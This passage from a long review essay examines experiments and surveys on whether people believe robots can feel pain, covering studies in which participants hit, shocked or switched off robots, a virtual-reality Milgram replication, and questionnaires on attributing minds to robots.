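People who would never say on a questionnaire that a robot feels pain may still hesitate to hit one. Researchers have told people to strike, shock or switch off a real robot, and recorded whether they did it and how long they took. A reader can condemn Dr Richardson's scalpel without having to act, whereas a participant holding a mallet has to decide whether to use it. These experiments resemble Ruth's and are hard to interpret for the same reason, because the length of a pause doesn't show why someone paused.

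### Frank and the mallet

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that moves like an insect. Participants first watched the toy, which either ran around inside a partition or lay still. About a third then read that this was Frank, who is friendly and easily distracted, likes the colour red, and has been excited since he played with some other bugs last week. Another third read about an "object" that had been around the lab for a few months, got out of the building last week, and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing. The experimenter then handed each participant a mallet and told them to strike "Frank" or "the object".

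Darling and her colleagues measured hesitation as the time between the end of the instruction and the blow. If someone refused to strike, they recorded a time one second longer than that of the slowest person who did. The mean times, with the two stories combined, were as follows.

| Toy | Story | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 5.05 seconds | 4.44 seconds |
| Still | 6.45 seconds | 2.58 seconds |

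The stories made a clear difference only when the toy lay still. Movement made no significant difference overall, which fits poorly with Darling's view that people automatically associate a robot's movement with states of mind. The researchers suggest that some participants disliked insects and so may have been more eager to hit a scurrying toy. The toy's simple movements may also have disappointed participants after the stories.

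People who read about the object hesitated for 6.06 seconds on average, and people who read about Frank hesitated for 5.44, but the difference was not significant. Yet the story about the object mentions no feelings and never calls the toy "he". If people hesitated because they had come to think that the toy could suffer, Frank's story should have made them hesitate longer. Any history may make a thing seem less replaceable, or people who have just read that a toy is behaving oddly may want a closer look before they crush it.

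Participants also filled in part of a standard empathy questionnaire. Those who scored above the median for empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion for others, hesitated for 6.39 seconds, compared with 3.55 for the rest. Among people who saw the toy lying still, those with more empathic concern tended to hesitate longer if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not if they hadn't (−0.12). Darling told an interviewer in Lalji (2015), *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, that the name Frank and the backstory had "a huge effect on the high-empathy people". But the published analysis combined Frank's story with the other one, so it can't show that his name or personality made the difference.

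The link with empathic concern helps to answer the old objection that people may hesitate only because a robot looks valuable, because compassionate people have no special reason to overestimate the price of a toy. Darling and colleagues conclude that empathy contributed at least partly to the delay. That seems fair, though compassionate people may also be more reluctant to break somebody else's property or more worried about looking callous.

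Another scale measured how readily people identify with characters in novels and films. It didn't significantly predict hesitation, and the researchers suggest that imagination alone doesn't explain emotional reactions to physical robots. This could be a problem for the as-if reading, because if it were right, people who are easily engrossed in characters should also become engrossed in Frank. But high scorers hesitated somewhat longer (5.59 seconds against 4.33), and a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

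The paper doesn't report asking participants whether they believed the toy could feel anything. A survey afterwards asked why they had hesitated, and many expressed empathy. One wrote "I had sympathy with him", explaining that they too had been at the lab for only a few months. This is sympathy for a newcomer, and it tells us little about pain. The paper also gives "Will it hurt him?" as an example of a question that did not restart the clock. If a participant asked that in earnest, it would have been useful to ask what she thought the answer was.

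### Shocks and hammers

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told people to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor, but Milgram hid this from the participants. In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) repeated the procedure with a robot in the actor's place. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder and said things such as "My circuits cannot handle the voltage" and "That was too painful".

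All 20 participants in Bartneck and Hu's experiment gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and Hu copied, 40% of participants went to the maximum. That figure is fairly typical. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) found that 43.6% of people did so across 21 of Milgram's conditions. The participants who shocked the robot showed compassion for it, but they always continued when the experimenter urged them to.

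The 20 participants' compliance doesn't prove they thought the robot felt nothing, because many of Milgram's participants gave the maximum shock to a man they had good reason to believe was in pain. But if people had taken the robot's pain as seriously as a human's, we would expect some of the 20 to have refused. They may still have believed the robot felt some milder kind of pain. Because everyone gave the maximum shock, the experiment couldn't detect differences between participants, so Bartneck and Hu moved on to a harsher test.

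Researchers gave 25 design students a Crawling Microbug, a small robot that moves towards light, and a torch to steer it with. After three minutes, a laptop announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter gave the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot at once, before it could pass on its genes. For some students, the researchers had turned down one of the robot's light sensors so that it steered badly.

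Students hit the clever robots fewer times, as Darling and colleagues note. This result is hard to interpret because the groups were very small and students had to keep hitting the robot until it stopped moving and its lights went out. A reluctant student might have given it a series of taps or got it over with in one hard blow. Bartneck and Hu had also planned to time how long people hesitated, but the camera recorded no sound for two thirds of the participants. Bartneck and Hu speculate that participants may have seen the robot as "sort of alive". Most of the students giggled or laughed as they hit it, which could have been amusement or nerves.

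### Robots that ask to stay on

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play a code-breaking game for eight minutes with iCat, a robot with a cat's face. The robot gave either good or bad advice, and was either polite or pushy. Participants knew they would have to switch it off afterwards, and that this would erase its memory and personality for ever. When the time came, the robot begged them not to. As they turned the dial, its speech slowed, like that of the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

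All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds if it had been clever and polite, 17.7 if it had been only polite, 15.3 if only clever, and 11.8 if neither. Each group had just 8 or 11 people, and times varied a great deal within groups.

Bartneck and colleagues infer from this that people saw the clever robot as more alive. They reason that switching off a robot can be bad for it only if it is to some degree alive, and that people would not otherwise care. But people may hesitate without thinking that the robot has anything to lose. Most of us would hesitate before deleting the only copy of a friend's novel, and these participants had read that they were about to destroy a personality that had just helped them win a game. Some may simply have been listening, since the robot talked the whole time and the clock ran until the dial reached "off". Even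 if participants did see the robot as alive, they may not have thought it could feel pain, just as people think oak trees are alive but don't think they feel pain.

Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, point out that nobody asked the participants in Bartneck's studies whether the robot seemed to be a living being. They add that Bartneck and Hu later acknowledged this and said they had made the assumption to stimulate discussion.

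In the Dutch study the experimenter told people to switch the robot off, but Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, let participants choose. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions about their preferences. With some people the robot joked and talked about itself, claiming for instance to have eaten a pizza as big as itself, while with others it kept to the task. A voice from a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot cried out that they mustn't, because it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

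Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not. The 14 people who left it on explained why, and some gave more than one reason:

- Eight felt sorry for it because of the fear it had expressed.
- Six did not want to act against its will.
- Three said they had been free to choose.
- Two wondered whether it would go on interacting with them.
- Two were afraid of doing something wrong.
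- One was surprised by the objection.

A 21-year-old man wrote of the robot, "He asked me to leave him on, because otherwise he would be scared." He added that a good person does not want to make anything or anyone experience fear. This is much better evidence of belief than a pause, because he based a judgment about what he ought to do on how the robot would feel. He may still have been describing a character the robot was playing. Leaving a robot on is also easy, so he could have done it because of a small doubt, without deciding whether the request was sincere. No one reports asking him whether the robot would really have been scared.

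The hesitation times fit the belief claim less well. Among people who switched off a protesting robot, those who had met the chatty version took 6.2 seconds on average, and those who had met the businesslike version took 14.4. If people hesitate because they credit a robot with feelings, we would expect them to hesitate longer over the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues think people needed time to make sense of the businesslike robot's outburst because it clashed with their impression of the robot. The times leave out everyone who never tried to switch the robot off, so they don't describe the people the plea affected most.

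Horstmann and colleagues conclude that the robot's objection made it seem more autonomous and alive. Their participants rated how alive and humanlike the robot seemed, but the paper uses only the ratings of how likeable it was. The other ratings might have shown whether people who left the robot on saw it as more alive than those who switched it off.

### A victim everyone knew to be unreal

The most useful comparison is an experiment without a robot. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) recreated Milgram's procedure in virtual reality, with a computer-generated woman as the victim. All 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real, and the researchers say that nobody could have confused her with a real person. Twenty-three participants saw and heard her throughout. She protested that she had never agreed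 to this and demanded to stop, and at the second-to-last shock her head slumped forward. The other 11 saw her only during a brief introduction. She then answered them by text and did not protest.

All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks. In the other group, 17 of the 23 did. The remaining six stopped early, three of them with only one shock left to give. Twelve of the 23 said afterwards that they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11. Five of these 12 said they knew Milgram's study well, which may have affected how they behaved.

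Near the end the woman failed to answer a question, which counted as a mistake under the rules. People who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before saying "Incorrect", compared with 7 seconds for those who couldn't. Eight people repeated the question to her. One called out "Hello? Hello?" and, apparently worried, told the experimenter that she wasn't answering. Two stressed the right answers as they read out the options, and later admitted they had been trying to help her. The visible woman had sometimes paused earlier as if she were thinking, which may explain part of the wait but doesn't explain the attempts to help.

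These people did nearly everything that participants do with robots, and for longer. If people can delay for 23 seconds over a victim they know is an animation, they can delay for six seconds over a Hexbug without believing that the toy can feel.

A supporter of the belief claim can answer that the participants did believe it, at some level. Slater and colleagues come close to saying this when they distinguish people's explicit knowledge that nobody was being hurt from an "implicit knowledge" that their actions were making another entity suffer. They argue that waiting made sense only given the implicit knowledge. "Knowledge" can't be the right word, since nobody was suffering and people can't know something false. They might mean an unconscious belief, or something weaker such as an alief.

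They argue that people at a horror film may scream but don't expect to change what happens, whereas these participants acted as though their choices mattered. But their choices did matter, since pressing the button made a woman on a screen cry out and not pressing it spared them the sight. Someone playing a driving game will likewise swerve to avoid a pedestrian without having to believe, even implicitly, that the pedestrian could be hurt. Several participants said they had to keep reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening. This suggests they had a strong impression that they were hurting someone, which they countered with a belief that they weren't.

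Their concern does seem to have been for the victim. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018), 40 people went through a similar simulation. Compared with 20 people who had not, they paid more attention to words connected with the victim than to words connected with the experimenter. So worry about pleasing the experimenter does not fully explain people's discomfort, at least with a virtual human. But people can also be concerned for a fictional character, as the woman weeping over *An Affair to Remember* was.

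### Sweat, heartbeats and brain activity

People can choose their words and, to some extent, how long they wait, but they have much less control over how much they sweat. Skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats, is a common measure of arousal. In Slater's experiment, people who could see the woman had higher skin conductance around the time of a shock, particularly for the later shocks. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 74 at the start of the test and 78 at the end. In the text group, it rose from 78 to 82 and fell back to 79. Both groups pressed the same buttons and heard the same buzz, so the difference must come from seeing and hearing her, from her protests, or from both.

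In 2013, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues measured people's bodily reactions to a video of somebody torturing a Pleo, the toy dinosaur from Darling's workshop, and another of somebody treating it normally. The torture video produced more arousal and more negative feelings, and people expressed concern for the dinosaur. Unlike in the Hexbug experiment, those who readily identify with fictional characters reacted more strongly. That fits the as-if reading well, though watching a screen may itself encourage people to respond as they do to films.

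The same group then scanned people's brains with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, while they watched videos of somebody mistreating a human or a Pleo. Horstmann and colleagues report that both videos produced similar activity in limbic structures, which are involved in emotion, but that activity in one area, the right putamen, was greater when the victim was human.

In 2015 Yutaka Suzuki and colleagues used EEG to record the brain's electrical activity while people looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some in painful situations, such as a knife cutting a finger. A later part of the brain's response was larger for painful pictures of both human and robot hands. An earlier part seemed to be larger for painful pictures only when the hand was human, though the evidence for this difference was marginal.

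These measures address one doubt about what people say, which is that they may only be being polite, because politeness doesn't make people sweat. The participants really were upset, or at least aroused, but the measures don't show why. A sweating palm could mean that someone believes the dinosaur is suffering, that she can't stand the noise it makes, or that she is absorbed in its story. Slater and colleagues grant that a violent film might produce the same kinds of bodily response. Brain scans have the same limitation unless we know what the activity would look like in somebody who was moved but did not believe the robot was in pain. The EEG result is especially hard to read as evidence of belief, since participants were looking at photographs, and a picture of a knife in a finger is unpleasant even for someone who knows that the finger is plastic.

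### Other reasons to hesitate

Riddoch and Cross interviewed people at length about their hesitation to hit a robot, which earlier researchers had mostly not done. Their participants spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, which did tai chi and asked them what to put on a shopping list. Later the experimenter gave each of them safety goggles and a metal mallet, and told them to give the robot "one hard hit on the head". She stopped them once they had stood up to do it. All but three were ready to go ahead. The 65 people whose interviews the researchers analysed gave many reasons for hesitating or being reluctant.

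- The cost of the object: 25 people thought about how expensive the robot was, although the experimenter had said that it would break in a way that was easy to repair.
- The experimenter's expectations: 37 did not want to hit it but thought they had to for the sake of the experiment. Six wondered whether the instruction was a joke.
- How one will look: four suspected a test of their own morality, and three thought of Milgram.
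- Dislike of violence: 30 disliked destroying property in general. One said that smashing a toaster would bother them too, because engineers had worked hard on it.
- Empathy without belief: 24 felt torn, because they were upset about hitting something that they knew was a machine. One described feeling protective towards Pepper while knowing "that it's got no emotions".

Some of the delay had other causes. Thirty people needed time to take in the instruction, and 18 were distracted by the mallet, which a few of them had expected to be plastic. Such delays could easily make up a good part of a hesitation of a few seconds.

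Other participants spoke of the robot as more than an object. Nine compared hitting it to hitting a child, a puppy or some other creature that couldn't fight back, and 16 felt a connection to it. Riddoch and Cross count 33 people who spoke of the robot as a social presence, or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. We can't tell how many of them mentioned pain, and calling a robot "he" doesn't mean believing it feels pain. But seven people reported no thoughts or emotions about hitting the robot, and five were looking forward to it.

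The studies differ in how many of these explanations they can exclude.

| Study | Controls | What could still explain the reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Darling and colleagues, Hexbug | A small toy, the same blow in every group, and a measure of trait empathy | Concern about looking callous, curiosity after reading the story, empathy without belief |
| Bartneck and Hu, shocks | Only a comparison with Milgram's results | Any of the five reasons could explain the compassion people showed |
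| Bartneck and Hu, hammer | The same task with a clever or a clumsy robot | Reluctance to waste a clever robot, differences in how hard people hit |
| Bartneck and colleagues, iCat | Participant alone with the robot, the same dial in every group | Loss of a useful partner, listening to the robot, empathy without belief |
| Horstmann and colleagues, Nao | Experimenter out of the room, free choice, a silent robot for comparison | Awareness of the cameras, habit of granting requests, surprise, empathy without belief |
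| Riddoch and Cross, Pepper | A robot described as easy to repair, open questions afterwards | All five, and people mentioned most of them |
| Slater and colleagues, virtual woman | The same task with a hidden victim, no object to damage | Dislike of the sight and sound, concern about looking callous, empathy without belief |

Empathy without belief is the hardest of the five to exclude. Using a cheap robot or leaving the room can help researchers exclude others, but a person who feels for the robot and believes it is in pain may pause just as long as someone who feels for it without believing that. None of the robot studies reports asking participants directly whether they thought the machine could feel what was about to happen to it.

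### Does conduct reveal a belief that people disown?

Those who think reluctance to hurt a robot shows a belief that it feels pain can point out that people are poor judges of themselves. Slater and colleagues note that Milgram's results show how unreliable people are when they predict what they or others would do in situations like his experiment. If someone says a robot is only a machine but can't bring herself to hit it, perhaps we should trust what she does over what she says. We often do this when, for example, a man insists he isn't afraid of dogs but always crosses the road to avoid them.

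Longer pauses, more sweat and brain activity closer to that seen when the victim is human do not meet Coghlan's standard, which requires a different kind of response. Slater's experiment supports him, because people reacted strongly to a victim they were certain was unreal.

Behaviour in these experiments can also be used as evidence against belief in robot pain. Everyone shocked the robot, everyone switched off iCat, all but three were ready to hit Pepper, and 30 of the 43 people who heard Nao beg switched it off anyway. If what people do is a better guide to their beliefs than what they say, most of these people apparently did not believe they were doing serious harm. Those under orders may have believed it and obeyed anyway, as Milgram's participants did, but Horstmann's participants were free to leave Nao on.

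Coghlan's standard may be a little too strict, since differences of degree can be informative with the right comparison. If people hesitated much longer over a robot than over an animated version that looked, sounded and cost the same, one possible explanation would be that they believed the robot felt pain. None of these experiments made that comparison.

The reasons participants gave offer the strongest hints of something other than a dislike of violence. One participant who expected to hit Pepper hoped that it was switched off, because otherwise "he can probably feel pain and react". A dislike of violence would not depend on whether the robot was on. This person thought the robot could be hurt when it was on but not when it was off, and wanted to act accordingly, as a person who believed it could feel pain would. Part of the worry may have been about the reaction, since 13 people were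 afraid that the robot would scream, hit back or move unexpectedly. The word "probably" also suggests that the participant had not ruled pain out but was not sure of it.

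## Studies that ask whether the robot's mind is real

Nobody asked the participant who hoped Pepper was switched off whether a robot can really feel pain. Datteri observed in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (2025) that few experiments with robots were designed to study whether people believe robots really have minds. Researchers who have studied this asked mostly about minds, thoughts or emotions, and seldom about pain. Their results still matter here because someone who thinks a robot has no mind can't consistently think it is in pain. But someone who says a robot has a mind may mean one that only calculates.

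### Polite to a computer

The best-known denials come from people who had used desktop computers. In a 1994 experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues, Stanford students read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and then took a test. The computer marked their answers and praised its own teaching, but it never called itself "I" or mentioned emotions. Ten students then rated its performance on the same machine, and another ten did so on an identical machine in a different room. People tend to rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when somebody else does. The students did the same for the computer, giving it an average rating of 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other one. Participants in these experiments insisted that they had not been polite to a computer.

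Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed this and similar experiments, in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, returned favours to them and responded to their "personalities". They argued that anthropomorphism, meaning a sincere belief that the computer has human characteristics, can't explain the results. They thought people applied social rules mindlessly, without considering whether the rules suited a machine. This takes the participants' denials at face value. But in a 1996 book, Byron Reeves and Nass wrote of such reactions that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic", which would mean the students did briefly believe there was someone to be polite to.

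The experiment can't show which description is right. The students were wrong to deny that they had been polite, but people often misjudge what has influenced them. A student could be mistaken about that and still be right that she doesn't think computers have feelings.

Reeves and Nass thought people reacted this way because their brains had evolved among living creatures, so experience with computers should not weaken the reaction. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people and found no difference, with an average of 5.7 on both machines. ("CASA", the name of Nass's theory, stands for "computers are social actors".) Heyselaar concludes that people may react socially only to technology that is new to them. However, both averages are close to the polite group's average in 1994, and she allows that participants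 may have been polite in both rooms because they assumed the two computers shared data.

*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults under 30 no longer react socially to computers, while people aged about 43 to 51 still do. The reaction therefore looks more like a habit some people formed when computers were new than an automatic belief that everyone shares. In *One size fits all?* (2026), which used a task that measures everyday consideration for others, participants were not considerate towards robots in the way they are towards humans, even after the researchers had adapted the task to suit robots.

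### Casual descriptions and considered views

Ruth said "It's hurting" about the robot in front of her, but when questioned she said "Of course not." Susan Fussell and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2008. Their participants saw a photograph of a robot or human interviewer and read transcripts of a health interview in which the interviewer was polite or rude. They then summarised the conversation and marked adjectives as true or false of the interviewer. Later they filled in a survey about whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings. Participants described the robot in strongly human terms in their summaries and adjective choices, but in the survey they credited robots with very little capacity for moods, attitudes or feelings.

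This could mean that people's first impressions include a belief that they drop on reflection. But the summaries were about one interviewer in one conversation, while the survey was about what such a machine would be like in general. Anyone summarising a rude interview will call the interviewer rude, and needs no view about whether it has moods to do so. If Clark and Fischer are right that people switch between the character and the machine, participants described the character first and the machine later, without changing their minds.

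People's considered views did change a little. Those who had read the robot's interview tended to describe robots in more human terms in the later survey than those who had read the human's interview. Fussell and colleagues expected that people would think of robots in the abstract as more human as they dealt with more of them. Heyselaar's result suggests the opposite for computers, at least in how politely people treat them.

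In 2020 Jaime Banks, who studies how people communicate with machines, compared asking people whether a robot has a mind with testing them indirectly. Participants saw one of three robots or a human, and took five tests of whether they attributed thoughts and feelings to it. In a false-belief test, for example, people have to predict what someone who is mistaken about the facts will do. In other tests they inferred an emotion from a face or a voice. When the robots gave cues similar to the human's, people responded to them much as they did to the human. But these responses were unrelated to whether people said the robot had a mind.

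The tests can't establish that participants unconsciously believed the robot had a mind, and that the direct question missed this belief, because we can work out what a cartoon character falsely believes just as well as we can for a neighbour. The result fits better with people using the intentional stance, as the novice does when she defends her queen, and answering the question about minds on other grounds. Only about 10 to 20% of participants explained a facial expression by an emotional state, which is fewer than one might expect.

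### Does Ray have a mind?

Koban and Banks (2023) found that people were divided when asked directly whether a robot had a mind, although researchers often write that people deny it. *It feels, therefore it is* reanalysed six studies in which a total of 967 people watched or met a humanoid robot called Ray, which a hidden operator controlled using prepared responses. Afterwards, participants answered yes or no to whether Ray had "a mind", based on what they had seen and heard. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that it had each of 20 capacities, eight of which were capacities to feel, such as "feeling happy".

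| What people saw Ray do | Participants | Said that Ray has a mind | Mean rating for capacity to feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of mind-reading, on video | 125 | 29.6% | 2.68 |
| Tests of mind-reading, in person | 74 | 52.7% | 3.73 |
| Conversation, tasks and play, in person | 106 | 47.2% | 2.55 |
| Moral and immoral behaviour, on video | 176 | 38.1% | 3.01 |
| Morally ambiguous behaviour (students) | 76 | 55.3% | 3.36 |
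| Morally ambiguous behaviour (national sample) | 410 | 56.1% | 3.50 |

The published paper gives 70.4% for the group in the top row, with 88 people saying yes and 37 saying no. These two numbers seem to be swapped, because the regression for that study only makes sense with them reversed. With the correction, 465 of the 967 participants, or 48%, said that Ray had a mind.

That is a lot of people, but having a mind is not the same as being able to feel pain. The mean rating for feeling was below the midpoint of 4 in all six studies. In the study with conversation, tasks and play, the ratings varied too little (a standard deviation of 1.26) for everyone who said yes to have rated Ray's capacity to feel at 4 or more, so some of them must have said that Ray had a mind while doubting that it could feel much. They may have meant that it could follow a conversation. A human was operating Ray, so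 they had seen some real evidence of intelligence.

People who gave Ray higher ratings for feeling were nevertheless more likely to say that it had a mind. Koban and Banks combined the six studies and found that, among people who gave the same ratings for Ray's other capacities, each extra point for feeling multiplied the odds of saying Ray had a mind by 1.76. For someone equally likely to say yes or no, one more point would raise the chance of a yes to 64%, and two more points to 76%. The link with ratings for perceiving and acting was weaker (1.40 per point), and there was no clear link with ratings for social and moral judgement (1.08).

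Koban and Banks point out that either judgment could influence the other. People may notice signs of feeling in Ray and conclude that it has a mind, or they may decide quickly that it has a mind and then choose ratings that match. A participant who tends to rate robots generously would also score high on both. The link is only moderate, but it counts against the idea that the ratings are meaningless, since people who agree that a robot can feel are also more willing to say bluntly that it has a mind. It doesn't show that they mean either statement literally, because someone describing a fictional character would also credit it with both feelings and a mind.

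One advantage of a yes-or-no question over a scale is that it doesn't treat having a mind as a matter of degree. *The Awareness Attribution Scale* (Sarda Gou, Marchesi and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 Italians to rate a rock, a humanoid robot, a dog and a human on 14 statements, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The averages were 1.16 for the rock, 2.68 for the robot, 3.77 for the dog and 4.90 for the human. These averages don't show that people think a robot is about halfway between a rock and a dog in awareness, because some of the statements, such as "can know where it is" and "can plan actions to achieve desired results", are true in a plain sense of many robots, and nobody would say them of a rock. A participant could agree with these, reject "can have intense experiences", and end up with a middling average while being certain that robots feel nothing.

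### Realists, anti-realists and agnostics

Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, ran the pilot survey based on Datteri's folk-ontological stances. They wanted to know what people assume about the reality of robots' mental states, and they gave people who were unsure a way to say so. Their 66 participants, with a median age of 27, filled in a questionnaire in Swedish. They chose the statement that best matched their view of today's robots:

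- Realism: robots today do have thoughts and intentions.
- Anti-realism: they have no "genuine" thoughts or intentions.
- Agnosticism: the participant doesn't know whether they have any.

They then chose among similar statements about whether robots, including future ones, *can* have thoughts and intentions.

| | Anti-realist | Agnostic | Realist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's robots | 71.2% (47 people) | 24.2% (16) | 4.5% (3) |
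| Robots in principle | 51.5% (34) | 30.3% (20) | 18.2% (12) |

Anti-realists mostly explained that robots run programs and lack a biological basis or consciousness. Several thought robots could simulate thinking, but by a process fundamentally different from ours. Agnostics mentioned the limits of their own knowledge, uncertainty about what AI can do, or the vagueness of "thinking". The few realists about today's robots also said the answer depends on the definition, so even they may have been using "thoughts" in a sense that doesn't imply experience.

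None of these figures is about pain. Thellman and colleagues asked only about thoughts and intentions, and they avoided the word "mind" because it also covers feelings. The earlier studies suggest that people would be at least as doubtful about pain, but this is a guess. Readers were much more willing to say that Jimmy saw red than that it felt pain, and people gave Ray higher ratings for perceiving and acting than for feeling.

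The researchers also used a small convenience sample. Even in a random sample of 66 people, three realists would be compatible with a true share of anything from about 1% to 13%. The wording may have affected the answers too. The anti-realist statement about today's robots includes the word "genuine" and the realist statement doesn't, so someone who thinks that robots have thoughts of a sort could agree with both but had to pick one. The statement about robots in principle omits "genuine", which may account for some of the fall in anti-realism. Most of the fall is probably because it is easier to grant that something could happen one day than that it has happened.

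Participants next rated 15 claims meant to make them reflect, such as "Bacteria can think" and "Thinking requires a nervous system", and then again chose a statement about robots in principle. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer as before. Thellman and colleagues take this as a tentative sign that the answers express belief rather than acceptance, because people tend to revise what they have merely accepted when it conflicts with other things they think. This is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge, because the exercise was short and gave nobody a new reason to change. Someone who had only accepted an answer as a policy would have kept it too. Participants may also have remembered what they ticked a few minutes earlier. Gendler would also expect belief to be the state that responds to evidence.

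The agnostic category is the most useful addition, because a yes-or-no question would have forced a quarter of the participants to guess or round off their view. But Thellman and colleagues count both uncertainty and having no belief as agnosticism, so their figures can't separate someone who has never thought about robots from someone who has and finds the question hard. A person who thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that a robot has thoughts might also call herself either an agnostic or an anti-realist.

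### Why the answers differ so much

About half of Koban and Banks's participants said that Ray had a mind, but fewer than one in twenty of the Swedish participants were realists about today's robots. The missing "don't know" option can't explain this difference on its own. Even if all 16 agnostics had said yes when forced to choose, only 29% of the Swedish participants would have said yes, slightly below the lowest of the six figures for Ray.

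"A mind" may sound less demanding than "thoughts and intentions", especially next to a statement about *genuine* thoughts, and Swedes and Americans may differ. The most interesting possibility is that people answer differently when they have just seen a robot do something. Ray had a name, a face and a voice, and participants had to judge from what they had seen and heard, whereas the Swedes were thinking about robots in general. Fussell's participants also credited robots with less when they moved from a particular robot interviewer to robots in general.

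Supporters of the belief claim could say that contact with a robot makes people believe in its mind, as it may have done with Ruth. On the as-if reading, contact gives people a character, which they describe when the researcher asks about the robot. Both explanations predict that people will say yes more often after meeting Ray. Asking the same people again a week later, or asking separately about Ray the machine and Ray the character, would have helped to distinguish them.

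### Children

Adults usually know what they are expected to say about robots, but young children may not. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports the study of 90 young people in which 60% said that the robot had feelings. At the end of each session, an experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn at a game and put it in a closet while it objected. Each child was then interviewed for 50 minutes, which gave her much more room than a tick-box to explain what she meant. But she had just watched Robovie protest, and may still have been talking about the character she had been playing with.

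Some psychologists argue that children who credit robots with minds during play are not pretending. Koban and Banks also cite research in which children and adolescents treated social robots as partly alive and partly not. If that is what children think, a yes-or-no answer will misrepresent their view. A child might believe that a robot has real feelings of a kind that only robots have, without believing that it hurts as a puppy does.

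Belief in a robot's feelings doesn't always make children kind to it. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues placed a robot in the hallway of a Japanese shopping mall, where some children insulted it, repeatedly blocked its way, and kicked and punched it. Over 13 days, the researchers asked 23 of these children, aged 5 to 9, why they had done it, whether the robot seemed human-like, and whether it would suffer. Most considered it human-like, and had abused it because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed doing so. About half believed it could perceive what they were doing to it.

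A child might think that the robot detected a kick, as a phone detects a tap, without thinking that it suffered. Still, it would be odd for a child to insult the robot to see how it would react if she was sure that it perceived nothing. If some of these children did think that the robot suffered, they hit it anyway, as children sometimes hit their brothers and sisters. So people might hit a robot they think can feel for reasons other than obedience to an experimenter.

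Nomura and colleagues interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so their study can't show that belief makes no difference to how children behave. Any child who left the robot alone because they thought it would suffer wasn't in the sample. More recently, Teresa Flanagan and colleagues asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, a Roomba vacuum cleaner and the humanoid robot Nao. The children's answers about whether the machines have experiences grouped separately from their answers about whether the machines deserve moral treatment. This suggests that even young children can separate what a machine feels from how people should treat it.

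### How far to trust a denial

Koban and Banks suggest that participants in earlier research may have denied that a robot had a mind because they didn't want to look foolish. They may have realised that they had broken a norm by being sociable with a very simple machine, and been reluctant to report what they had experienced. Ruth could be one of these people, since she had just spared a toy in front of an experimenter. Koban and Banks add that this reluctance may fade as norms about robots change. If so, a rise in the number of people who say that robots have minds could partly reflect greater candour rather than more belief.

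Embarrassment can't be overwhelming, however, because about half of the people who saw Ray said it had a mind. It also doesn't explain the Swedish results well. Those participants hadn't been polite to a robot or refused to hit one beforehand, so they had no such behavior to explain away, yet they denied robots' thoughts and intentions more often than people who had met Ray denied that it had a mind.

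Another worry is that the question prompts a textbook answer. People have often heard that "robots only do what they're programmed to do", and a participant may repeat it without having examined it. Even so, an opinion picked up from others can be sincere. Most of us believe that the sun is a star because a teacher or a book told us so. If people abandoned the textbook answer as soon as they had to think, we would have reason to doubt its sincerity, but 31 of the 34 Swedes who denied that robots can have thoughts and intentions kept that view after reflecting. Their median confidence was 4 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the realists, although there were so few realists that the difference could be chance.

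A yes has different weaknesses as evidence of belief. The speaker may be describing a character, using "mind" for whatever lets a machine answer questions, or following the researchers, who introduced the robot as Ray and called it "she". As with the ratings of Jimmy's pain, ambiguity weakens a no less, though some people could say no without ruling out feelings. A child might think that robots have their own kind of feelings, and an adult might not use the word "mind" for anything without a soul. Koban and Banks note that people can refuse to count a robot as a being because of its origin, whatever abilities they see in it.

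A denial is usually clearer than an affirmation, but it may be less candid. It also reflects only what the person thinks when she gives it. Koban and Banks describe research in which older adults thought of a voice assistant as a companion while chatting with it and as a tool while using it for a task. If asked during a task, they would probably have said, sincerely, that it was only a tool. Similarly, the robot had been silent for an hour when Ruth said "Of course not", so her answer may not show what she thought while she was interacting with it.

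## Comments, user reports and surveys about feeling in machines

Everyone in the experiments described so far was answering a researcher or following instructions. People also talk about hurt machines unprompted, and a researcher's cues can't explain those remarks. But people who comment online are often joking, and nobody asks them afterwards what they meant.

### Comments on broken and kicked robots

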